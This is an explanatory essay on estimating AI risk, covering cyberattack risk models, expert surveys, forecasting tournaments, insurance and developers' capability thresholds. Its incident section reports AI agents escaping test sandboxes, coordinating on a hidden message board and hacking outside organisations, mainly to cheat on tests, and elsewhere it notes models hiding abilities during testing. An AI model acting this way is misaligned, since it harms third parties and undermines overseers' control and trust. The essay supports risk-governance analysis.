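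The specialists disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the loss per attack, than about the chance that a step succeeds, perhaps partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. They also disagreed more about quantities as the tasks got harder, so the estimates are least certain for the most capable AI.

Because such exercises take weeks or months, Murray and colleagues also prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. In the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. The increases in total risk calculated from the two sets of answers could differ more than tenfold.

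Across the nine models, AI at the October 2025 level raised expected losses in seven and lowered them in two. The simulated specialists reasoned that AI tools could mislead or slow down some attackers. However, part of the decrease came from how they expressed uncertainty. For quantities, the researchers calculate the mean from a minimum *a*, a best guess *m* and a maximum *b*:

mean = (*a* + 4*m* + *b*) / 6

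Suppose the baseline for yearly attacks has a minimum of 10, a best guess of 20 and a maximum of 150, which gives a mean of 40. If a simulated specialist lowers only the maximum, to 30, the mean falls to 20 and the estimated risk halves. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage.

### What the researchers have checked

The baseline estimates are the best supported, because many come from records of attacks from before criminals widely used AI. To test whether expert review catches mistakes, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. But one reviewer and three false figures are too few to show whether expert review would catch subtler errors.

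Murray and colleagues also checked the simulated specialists. The specialists rated harder tasks as more dangerous, responded sensibly to changes in the attackers' skill or the defences, and largely agreed with one of two groups of human experts. The researchers acknowledge, however, that two groups can agree and both be wrong.

Better evidence would come from comparing predictions with events. Murray and colleagues want to publish forecasts before experiments that measure how much AI helps people with cyber tasks. They also want to check security firms' records of attacks for the changes they predicted. If a model predicts that damage will grow tenfold and yearly figures collected the same way show no change, something in the model is probably wrong. An increase would be harder to interpret, because AI, attackers and defences are all changing at once.

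The method's weaknesses matter most for rare and severe attacks. The experts' ranges cover uncertainty about the average loss, but not how much worse than average a single attack could be. If losses are heavy-tailed, the total is probably too low, and Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. They also favoured attacks that have happened before when choosing scenarios, and for simplicity they left out of their calculations any way an attack could succeed that analysts had not listed.

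Errors in testing could affect every scenario at once. If an AI model hides an ability during tests, or testers do not try hard enough to bring it out, all the risk estimates that depend on the model's score will be too low. The benchmarks also cannot distinguish a model that can do every task from a more dangerous successor.

Murray and colleagues expect the method to work for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but they have tested it in depth only on cyberattacks. Loss of control lacks a historical baseline because there is no record of the same harm occurring without AI.

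Even with these limits, the structure can help an organisation decide what to investigate. Suppose the hospital expects one serious attempt to exploit the retained credentials every five years, and thinks 1 in 25 would succeed. That gives a 0.8 per cent yearly chance of the $50 million failure, twice the 0.4 per cent at which the second check breaks even. If attempts could be four times rarer or more frequent, the chance ranges from 0.2 to 3.2 per cent, which includes the break-even point, so the hospital cannot decide. But if tests showed that its existing safeguards let through at most one attempt in 500, the chance would be no more than 0.16 per cent even at the highest rate of attack. The hospital could then decline the check without a more precise estimate of how often intruders will try.

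### Proposals for severe and unfamiliar failures

Wisakanto and colleagues' *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) takes a broader approach. According to Murray and colleagues, it has analysts work through a model's capabilities, knowledge and access to look for hazards, and then trace how each could lead to harm. This covers more ground but can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Analysts then place each scenario in a band of likelihood that spans orders of magnitude, using a short formula:

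P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

If the three probabilities are 1 in 2, 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, the result is 1 in 2,000. Bands suit this calculation because the errors multiply. If each probability could be wrong by a factor of ten, the result could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 if all three errors are in the same direction, and by a factor of about 50 in a more typical case where they are independent. An organisation whose limit is one in a million would learn that the risk is probably too high, even if the estimate is 50 times too high. An organisation whose limit is 1 in 1,000 would learn very little, because that limit is well within the margin of error.

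*Dark Speculation* (2025) starts from the problem that analysts cannot assign a probability to a catastrophe nobody has thought of. It proposes that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. Decision makers would then combine the results, and the groups would repeat the exercise as they learned more.

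Suppose the writers describe two disasters. The underwriters expect one every 200 years, costing $5 billion, and the other every 2,000 years, costing $100 billion. Together these add $75 million a year to the expected loss. A third disaster, expected every 1,000 years and costing $50 billion, would bring the total to $125 million a year.

Adding a separate scenario can only increase the total estimated risk, so a more imaginative group of writers will tend to produce a higher estimate. Vivid detail can also make a scenario seem more probable, even though each added detail makes it less probable. Keeping the underwriters independent of the writers partly protects against both problems. The proposal would help organisations find dangers they had overlooked, but the underwriters would have no more claims data on an AI catastrophe than anyone else.

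Touzet and colleagues want estimates as well as firm guarantees against the most severe events, but they concede that such guarantees are hard to give for trained models. They therefore call for research into AI that developers can prove is safe. They also want risk models to supply evidence for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

A guarantee has an advantage over a long chain of estimates because uncertainty compounds along the chain. If a safety case depends on ten independent claims and each has a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60 per cent.

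### What 272 experts estimated

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked experts directly for the chance of a catastrophe. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland led the study. It used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then change their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

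The study covered 24 categories of risk, from discrimination to dangerous capabilities. Experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by 2030, doing this for each category they knew about. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a comparable intangible harm such as the global collapse of democracy.

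On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if governments and companies continued as they were. If practical, cost-effective safeguards were adopted, five categories stayed above 10 per cent, and all 24 were at 5 per cent or more. The table shows the five categories with the highest average severity.

| Category | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 on current course (95% interval) | With practical safeguards |
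|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5 to 10% |

The intervals show how precisely the study measured the panel's average, and individual answers varied far more. About 120 participants claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities. If most of them answered, the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points, which is larger than the average. Since answers cannot be below zero, many experts must have given low figures and some very high ones. Saeri and colleagues report that the sharpest disagreement about severity was over the probability of catastrophe.

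The percentages are easy to misread without the study's definition of catastrophe, which includes a loss of $100 billion, about a thousandth of annual world economic output. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that each year. One expert might have had a $100 billion loss in mind and another a million deaths, and both would have assigned their points to the same category. The study therefore does not estimate the likelihood of human extinction.

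Adding up the categories also does not give the chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because that chance depends on how the risks are related. If 18 risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent if they were independent, but only 10 per cent if the same event caused all of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about this combined chance and warn readers not to infer it.

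The choice of participants may have raised the estimates, since people may specialise in a danger because it worries them. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk, and they chose the categories in which they counted as experts. Of the 826 invitations the researchers traced, 163 led to a completed survey. The researchers recruited other participants through open nominations and professional networks. They note that specialists in AI risk are not necessarily good forecasters, and they describe the figures as the panel's beliefs, not as measured frequencies.

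### Forecasting tournaments and their results

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. Specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records of predicting world events, made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them over several months. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent.

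The tournament also asked about catastrophes, which it defined as the death of a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues report that comparable forecasts for AI by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. Those figures do not contradict their panel's 21 per cent, because the tournament's definition requires 800 times as many deaths as the panel's and cannot be met by financial losses alone.

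In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's near-term forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent to the results that AI achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while specialists had given 24.6 per cent. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, and the superforecasters had underestimated it more.

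This doesn't show that the specialists are right about extinction. The institute found no clear difference in the groups' accuracy across all the near-term questions, and no clear link between people's accuracy on those questions and their views on extinction. A person can correctly predict that AI will solve hard mathematics problems and still be wrong about whether it will escape human control, how people would respond, and whether anyone would survive.

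### The case against extinction probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on such numbers at all. They first published the essay in 2024 and reissued it because they thought the estimates had become more influential but no more rigorous. They say talk of these probabilities serves to "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification".

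Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could justify an estimate to a sceptic. One way is to count similar events, as an insurer does when it uses past accidents to price a driver's policy. This requires a reference class, which is a set of earlier cases that resemble the one being forecast. Forecasters have proposed animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is what forecasters most need to know.

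Scientists can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory, as they can for an asteroid impact by combining the laws of motion with records of past impacts. No comparable theory exists for the behaviour of future AI and the societies that use it. Causal models like those for cyberattacks do not solve this problem, because experts modelling extinction would have to estimate almost every number without a baseline.

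That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. A sceptic might trust it if the forecaster had a good record, but the 3/*n* rule for tests without a failure applies to such records too. If a forecaster gives each of many unrelated disasters a 1 per cent chance when the true chance is 1 in 10,000, it would take about 300 forecasts to expose the error. Forecasts of human extinction can be checked against only one outcome.

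Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a government should be able to explain to the public why it limits people's freedom, especially when the limits hurt some groups more than others. Their example is restricting the open release of AI models, which would burden the companies and people who benefit from open models. An official who could cite only an expert estimate of a 3 per cent chance of extinction would not be giving those people a reason they could examine.

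Their claim is narrower than it may sound. They generally favor expressing forecasts as numbers, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on a long-running survey about AI. They do not object to extinction forecasts as academic work, and they accept that private decision makers may find them helpful.

### How the replies fare for extinction and for bounded losses

Supporters of estimation often reply that refusing to state a number only hides the judgement, because a government that permits the open release of AI models is acting on some view of the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that restricting freedom needs a justification that leaving people alone does not. But that is a principle about government, and someone who puts more weight on protecting the public could reject it.

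The reply is more persuasive when others can check the parts of an estimate. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing detailed estimates lets experts find exactly where they disagree. Two analysts whose estimates of ransomware losses differ tenfold may find that they disagree only about the number of attackers, and can then look for evidence about that. A 3 per cent chance of extinction, stated without a breakdown, doesn't show which assumptions are in dispute. If the forecaster breaks it down, experts can identify the disputed assumption, but they may have no way to test it.

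Others reply that forecasters can demonstrate their accuracy on nearer events. The institute's check shows that nearer events can test forecasts of AI progress, since it exposed a large error by both groups. Such tests could also work for cyber losses, which insurers and security firms record every year. A good record on nearer events is weak evidence that someone can forecast extinction, because the skills may not carry over.

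The Delphi study's figures imply that at least two of the 24 categories, on average, should produce a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds safeguards. If none does, that would be evidence against the panel's estimates, though weaker evidence if catastrophes tend to happen together or if safeguards have improved. Checking the estimates would also require agreement on whether AI had caused a given loss, which would be difficult for the broader categories, such as competition between developers.

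Another reply is that even a wide range of estimates can be enough for a decision. Suppose a $1 billion programme would halve the chance of extinction, and a government values each of 8 billion lives at $10 million. The programme is worth its cost if the chance of extinction is above 1 in 40 million. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the specialists' 3 per cent are both far above that, so their disagreement would not affect the decision. Even a $1 trillion restriction with the same effect would be worth its cost, since it would break even at a probability of 1 in 40,000.

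That ease is a reason for suspicion. With stakes this high, the calculation would justify almost any programme against any danger that somebody gave a one-in-a-million chance, including the alien invasion that Narayanan and Kapoor use as a comparison. The range is enough to justify the programme only if there is evidence for its lower end, which they deny. The claim that the programme would halve the risk also needs evidence. A government can justify some measures without estimating the chance of extinction. Protecting AI models from theft, for instance, also prevents ordinary crime.

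Ranges are more useful when the loss is bounded. Suppose safeguards cut the five-year chance of a catastrophe caused by weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 per cent, as the Delphi panel expected. If one such catastrophe costs $100 billion, the safeguards prevent an expected loss of $9 billion, or $1.8 billion a year. If the panel's figures are ten times too high, they prevent $180 million a year. Safeguards costing $100 million a year are worth buying in either case. Safeguards costing $1 billion a year are worth buying only if the panel has overstated the benefit by less than a factor of 1.8, so the government would need better evidence on cyber losses before paying for them.

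## What AI incidents and developers' decisions show

Records of real failures offer a way to check expert estimates. Public databases list thousands of incidents involving AI, and in 2026 developers disclosed that their own agents had broken into other organisations' computers. But a hospital that wanted to know how often agents misuse credentials like the ones its own agent retains would find few rates in these records, even though they describe many incidents.

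### Incident counts without a denominator

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and editors, who collect published reports of harm or near harm and group those about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that scans the news automatically. In both cases, the number of entries depends on more than how often AI fails:

recorded incidents = amount of use × failures per unit of use × share noticed × share reported

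Suppose recorded incidents involving agents rose from 100 to 300 in a year. If companies used agents ten times as much and nothing else changed, the failure rate fell by 70 per cent. If use stayed the same and journalists became three times as likely to report a failure, the rate did not change. An analyst needs a denominator to tell these cases apart, such as the number of deployments or the hours that agents worked, but companies rarely publish one.

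Counts also depend on what editors treat as one incident. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 OpenAI agents took part, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) is a single entry for break-ins at three organisations. It is dated September, although the break-ins happened between April and July. These two entries would become at least four incidents if counted by victim, and more than 700 if counted by agent.

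Reporting bias can exaggerate or understate severe failures. Journalists prefer to cover dramatic failures, which makes severe ones look like a larger share of the total than they are. But victims often don't notice an intrusion. The State of AI, a news site, reports that two of the three organisations in the OECD's entry did not know that anyone had broken in. A developer that searches its records and publishes the results also looks worse than one that never searches. California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to report critical safety incidents to the state, which should make reporting less selective. The state would still need figures on how much the AI systems are used to calculate an incident rate.

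The databases are more helpful for listing what could go wrong. The chipmaker NVIDIA uses both, among other sources, to compile its list of hazards (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*).

### The agent breaches of 2026

In July 2026, some OpenAI agents got out of their isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents exchanged messages through an internal system, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, mainly to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Anthropic then searched the records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems.

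Anthropic published the total number of test runs as well as the number that led to a break-in, so a rate can be estimated. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes its figures, which show that six of 141,006 runs led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If the runs were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000. But four of the six runs affected the same organisation, so it may be better to count three incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. The interval then widens to between 1 in 228,000 and 1 in 16,000.

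Neither rate applies directly to a hospital. Good Morning America reports that an outside contractor ran all three tests and that Claude's instructions described the test as a simulation without internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor had left the connection open. In a properly isolated run, a model would have had little chance of breaking into anything. If only 1,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be 6 in 1,000, which is more relevant to an agent with internet access. PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review looked specifically for signs that models had reached the internet. It could therefore have missed other misconduct.

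OpenAI's account does not include the number of runs the company reviewed. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the incident at OpenAI's request. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. If 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, 58 per cent of the agents on the board took part, but that does not show how many agents never found the board. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI chose the dates for the review and that nearly all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. OpenAI's timeline runs from 12 May, when an agent first left a message, to 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research network.

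OpenAI's other figures show that the breach rate depends heavily on the task and the safeguards, so a rate for the model means little without a description of both. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, but these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. OpenAI also found that the model's tendency to break into computer systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT normally uses.

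Much less information is available about Google and Meta. The Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* states that agents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic broke into hundreds of business and government systems in the US and Australia in 2026. It does not break down the total by company or give the number of runs that produced it.

Some people in the industry had long feared an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but they had not necessarily estimated its probability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers, including these four, and found that none gave probability scores for the risks it identified. The breaches therefore cannot show whether those policies had rated such events as too improbable.

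If the companies had published estimates, they could have learned a lot from even one event. Suppose a safety team was 90 per cent sure that the yearly chance of such a breach was 1 in 1,000, and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that it was 1 in 5. A breach within the year would be 200 times as likely if the higher figure were right, so after one happened, the team should be about 96 per cent sure of that figure.

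### What near misses can show

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot". Safety engineers use near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, to estimate how often such harm will occur. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done this since 1979. When something important fails at a reactor, the commission's analysts take that failure as given and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core melt.

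The hospital could do something similar. Suppose its staff stopped the agent from using its retained credentials outside its task four times in two years. If staff would miss 1 in 100 such attempts, and 1 in 10 missed attempts would cause the $50 million failure, the expected rate is 2 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.2 per cent a year. That is half the 0.4 per cent at which the second check breaks even. But four events in two years are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 a year. The chance of the large failure then ranges from 0.05 to 0.5 per cent a year, so the hospital still can't be sure whether the second check is worth its cost. The rate at which staff miss attempts is also a guess, though the hospital could improve it by staging attempts.

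This method works only if the near misses and the disaster share a cause. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig had gone seven years without an injury serious enough to keep someone off work when it exploded in 2010 and killed 11 people. Preventing falls and crushed fingers had not made a blowout less likely. Similarly, the 2026 breaches are evidence about agents that escape from tests, but they provide little evidence about whether someone will use a model to make a pathogen. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette that biological and chemical terrorism are more uncertain because there is less open research and there has been no major incident so far.

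It can also be hard to say what stopped a near miss from becoming worse. OpenAI reports that some agents refused to join the attack and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Nobody knows how often agents would act this way again, so an analyst cannot treat this behavior as a safeguard with a known failure rate.

Developers also change their models and safeguards after a near miss, so the old rate may no longer apply. Better monitoring may increase the number of recorded near misses while making a disaster less likely. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face.

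Near misses are useful only if the people who see them act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were getting out of their test environments. One of its teams saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know the message board existed. NASA's managers, by contrast, knew about the Shuttle's eroded O-rings and continued to launch it.

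### What insurers exclude and what they cover

Insurers lose money if they misjudge probabilities, so their decisions are some evidence of whether anyone can estimate AI risks. Since 2025 some have tried to avoid those risks while others have begun to sell cover for them.

In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, available from January 2026.

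In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover, developed by the start-up Armilla, for losses from malfunctioning AI tools. In an example from the *Financial Times*, the policy could pay for losses if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. An insurer can price this risk because it can test the chatbot and count its errors before selling the policy.

The exclusions are also partly a response to the risk that many customers will suffer losses from the same fault. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by a single AI fault. If 500 hospitals use copies of the same agent, insuring all of them does not spread the risk of a defect that the copies share.

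Insurers may exclude a risk even when its probability can be estimated. They may exclude AI losses because existing premiums were not set to cover them, or because holding enough capital for a very bad year would cost more than customers would pay. Ordinary property policies also exclude nuclear accidents, yet specialist pools insure nuclear plants up to a fixed limit.

Limits also make new cover easier to price, because the insurer needs to know less about the worst losses. Suppose an insurer offers the hospital $5 million of cover for $100,000 a year and expects to pay out 60 per cent of its premiums, in this case $60,000, in claims. It must then put the yearly chance of a claim for the full amount at no more than 1.2 per cent. The hospital can use that as a rough outside estimate for the failures the policy covers. But the insurer would pay $5 million whether the hospital lost $5 million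 or $50 million, so the hospital can't tell from the price which loss is more likely.

### How capability thresholds work

Developers of the most advanced models cannot wait for a record of disasters before acting. Many base their decisions on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that trigger predefined safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two such levels, High and Critical. In August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not "rule out" that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.

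OpenAI could act on the possibility that Astra had the ability, without showing that it probably did or that a disaster was likely, because the two mistakes it could make had very different costs. Suppose a pause costs $500 million, and treating a Critical model as an ordinary one would cause an expected $20 billion of harm. The pause is worthwhile if there is more than a 2.5 per cent chance that the model is at the Critical level. However, the $20 billion is itself a loss multiplied by a probability. With a threshold, the developer does not have to estimate that probability for every new model, but someone had to judge it to set the threshold.

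On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Two days later it began to release the model, but limited the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. Crossing the threshold led to safeguards but did not prevent release. Whether those safeguards are good enough depends on the residual risk, meaning how likely serious harm still is with them in place.

The main argument for capability thresholds is that testers can observe an ability before it harms anyone. Stelling and colleagues point out that other hazardous industries became safer by learning from accidents, and that AI developers may not get that chance if the first accident is irreversible. A crossed threshold should also be harder to dispute than a risk estimate. A manager who wants to release a model can cut its estimated risk tenfold by changing one uncertain assumption, but can't as easily deny that the model completed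 a hacking task.

That second advantage disappears if the company can change the threshold. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for hacking ability. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them, and the final framework, published in August, omitted them. They also report that Anthropic weakened a security standard a week before releasing a model that had to meet it. Many thresholds are also vague. Eight of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less for defining theirs in numbers, and some use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much help to an attacker is meaningful.

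### What capability thresholds leave out

A capability threshold does not account for exposure. If one developer offers a model to 100 vetted researchers and another offers an equally capable model to 500 million people, both models are in the same tier. Safeguards also affect the risk, as OpenAI's hundredfold difference between test and production settings shows. A threshold can determine which safeguards a model needs, but the developer still has to work out how much those safeguards reduce the risk.

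Thresholds also do not limit total risk. If ten models each fall just below a threshold, and each adds an independent 0.5 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophe, together they add almost 5 per cent without triggering any safeguards. Some frameworks make this worse by letting a company consider how much risk it adds to what others already create. Stelling and colleagues found such provisions in OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's they assessed. Several developers could each call their own contribution small while the total kept growing.

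None of the twelve developers stated how much risk it would accept as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI came closer than most on severity, counting harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars, but it does not say what probability of such harm would be too high. OpenAI scored highest for analysing and evaluating risk, at 28 per cent, and the median was 17 per cent.

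These scores are low partly because the reviewers marked developers against a framework based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer that thinks probabilities are useless for AI would score badly however careful it was. The reviewers work or have worked at SaferAI, the non-profit behind some of the causal models of cyberattacks. They also assessed published policies, which may differ from what companies do in private.

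### Risk ratings in words and numbers

Some developers do rate risk itself. Anthropic described the risk from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "very low" for Claude Opus 5 and "low" for the later Claude Opus 5.5. The change suggests that Anthropic thinks the risk has risen, but the labels alone do not show whether by 10% or tenfold.

People also interpret such words very differently. In 1951, American intelligence analysts agreed to report a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. A developer could avoid this by defining each word as a range of probabilities over a set period, such as "less than 1 in 1,000 in the year after release", and by explaining what evidence would change a model's rating from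 one word to the next.

Simkin and colleagues explain that NVIDIA first assigns each model a level from 1 to 5. It rates the model's intended use, abilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the level. This score reflects severity and context, and NVIDIA uses it to decide how much scrutiny the model gets. A model at level 5 needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. Engineering standards similarly use severity to set the amount of safety work.

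The detailed assessment then scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 for "very low probability" to 4 for "high probability". Each of the other four factors scores 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, arrive faster or are harder to detect or predict. NVIDIA includes likelihood, but its scale compresses large differences. If "very low" means one in a million and "high" means one in two, a "high" hazard is 500,000 times as likely as a "very low" one but scores only four times as much for frequency.

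The formula also has no term for the number of people harmed. A fatal dose for one patient is permanent and could be sudden, so it would score 4 for severity, the maximum. A sudden but temporary failure at 500 hospitals would score 2.5. Simkin and colleagues say the exact figure for an individual risk gives little insight and comparisons between risks are far more valuable, but this example shows that comparisons can also mislead.

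Stelling and colleagues praised NVIDIA for considering likelihood and severity together, but could not tell how the company scores each one. They gave it zero for defining a method of risk modelling. In NVIDIA's example, the risk score for a model that spreads disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after the company adds three safeguards. The reviewers found no explanation of why the score falls by that amount or why 5 would be acceptable.

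The example does not fit the formula either, because no combination of the listed scores gives 49. The nearest possible totals are 48 and 64. Starting from 48, the three safeguards can bring the score down to 5 only if blocking harmful requests reduces the frequency from "high" to "very low". NVIDIA would need test results to support such a strong claim about one filter. The example is only a template, but it shows that readers can be given a precise score without being told the assumption it depends on most.

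### Deriving capability thresholds from risk levels

In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung propose combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a direct limit on risk, such as a cap on how far a model may raise the chance of a cyberattack that causes a given amount of damage. The three researchers consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply reliably, so they recommend that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

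Suppose a developer decides that a model may raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by no more than 0.1 percentage points. Analysts estimate that a model at ability level 3 would help 50 criminal groups, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of carrying out such an attack. That would add about 0.05 points, which is within the limit. A model at level 4 would help 200 groups, each with a 1-in-20,000 chance, which would add about 1 point, ten times the limit. On these figures, the developer should require stronger safeguards from level 4. If the estimates could be ten times too low, level 3 might add 0.5 points, so the stronger safeguards should start there.

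Developers would then test each new model's capabilities without having to re-estimate the chance of a disaster each time. Outsiders could check the reasoning behind the threshold, and a company that wanted to raise it would have to say which estimate had changed. The proposal still requires probability estimates, and somebody still has to choose the limit. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include leading developers. Its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) lists acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit among the questions still under discussion, and says that the public should help settle them. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limits.

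The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) also wants developers to model risk as well as capability. It argues that quantitative models show whether a safeguard makes harm less likely or less severe. It accepts that the margin of error is unacceptably large for some risks, and for those it recommends working systematically through possible scenarios or sources of harm. A developer might therefore base its threshold for hacking on estimates of criminal groups and losses, and its threshold for loss of control on scenarios alone.

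Any threshold derived this way needs revising as the world changes. If the number of groups able to use a level 3 model rises from 50 to 500, the added risk rises to about 0.5 per cent, five times the limit, even though the model is the same. Stelling and colleagues found that ten of the twelve developers scored 10 per cent or less for monitoring such changes outside their own models.
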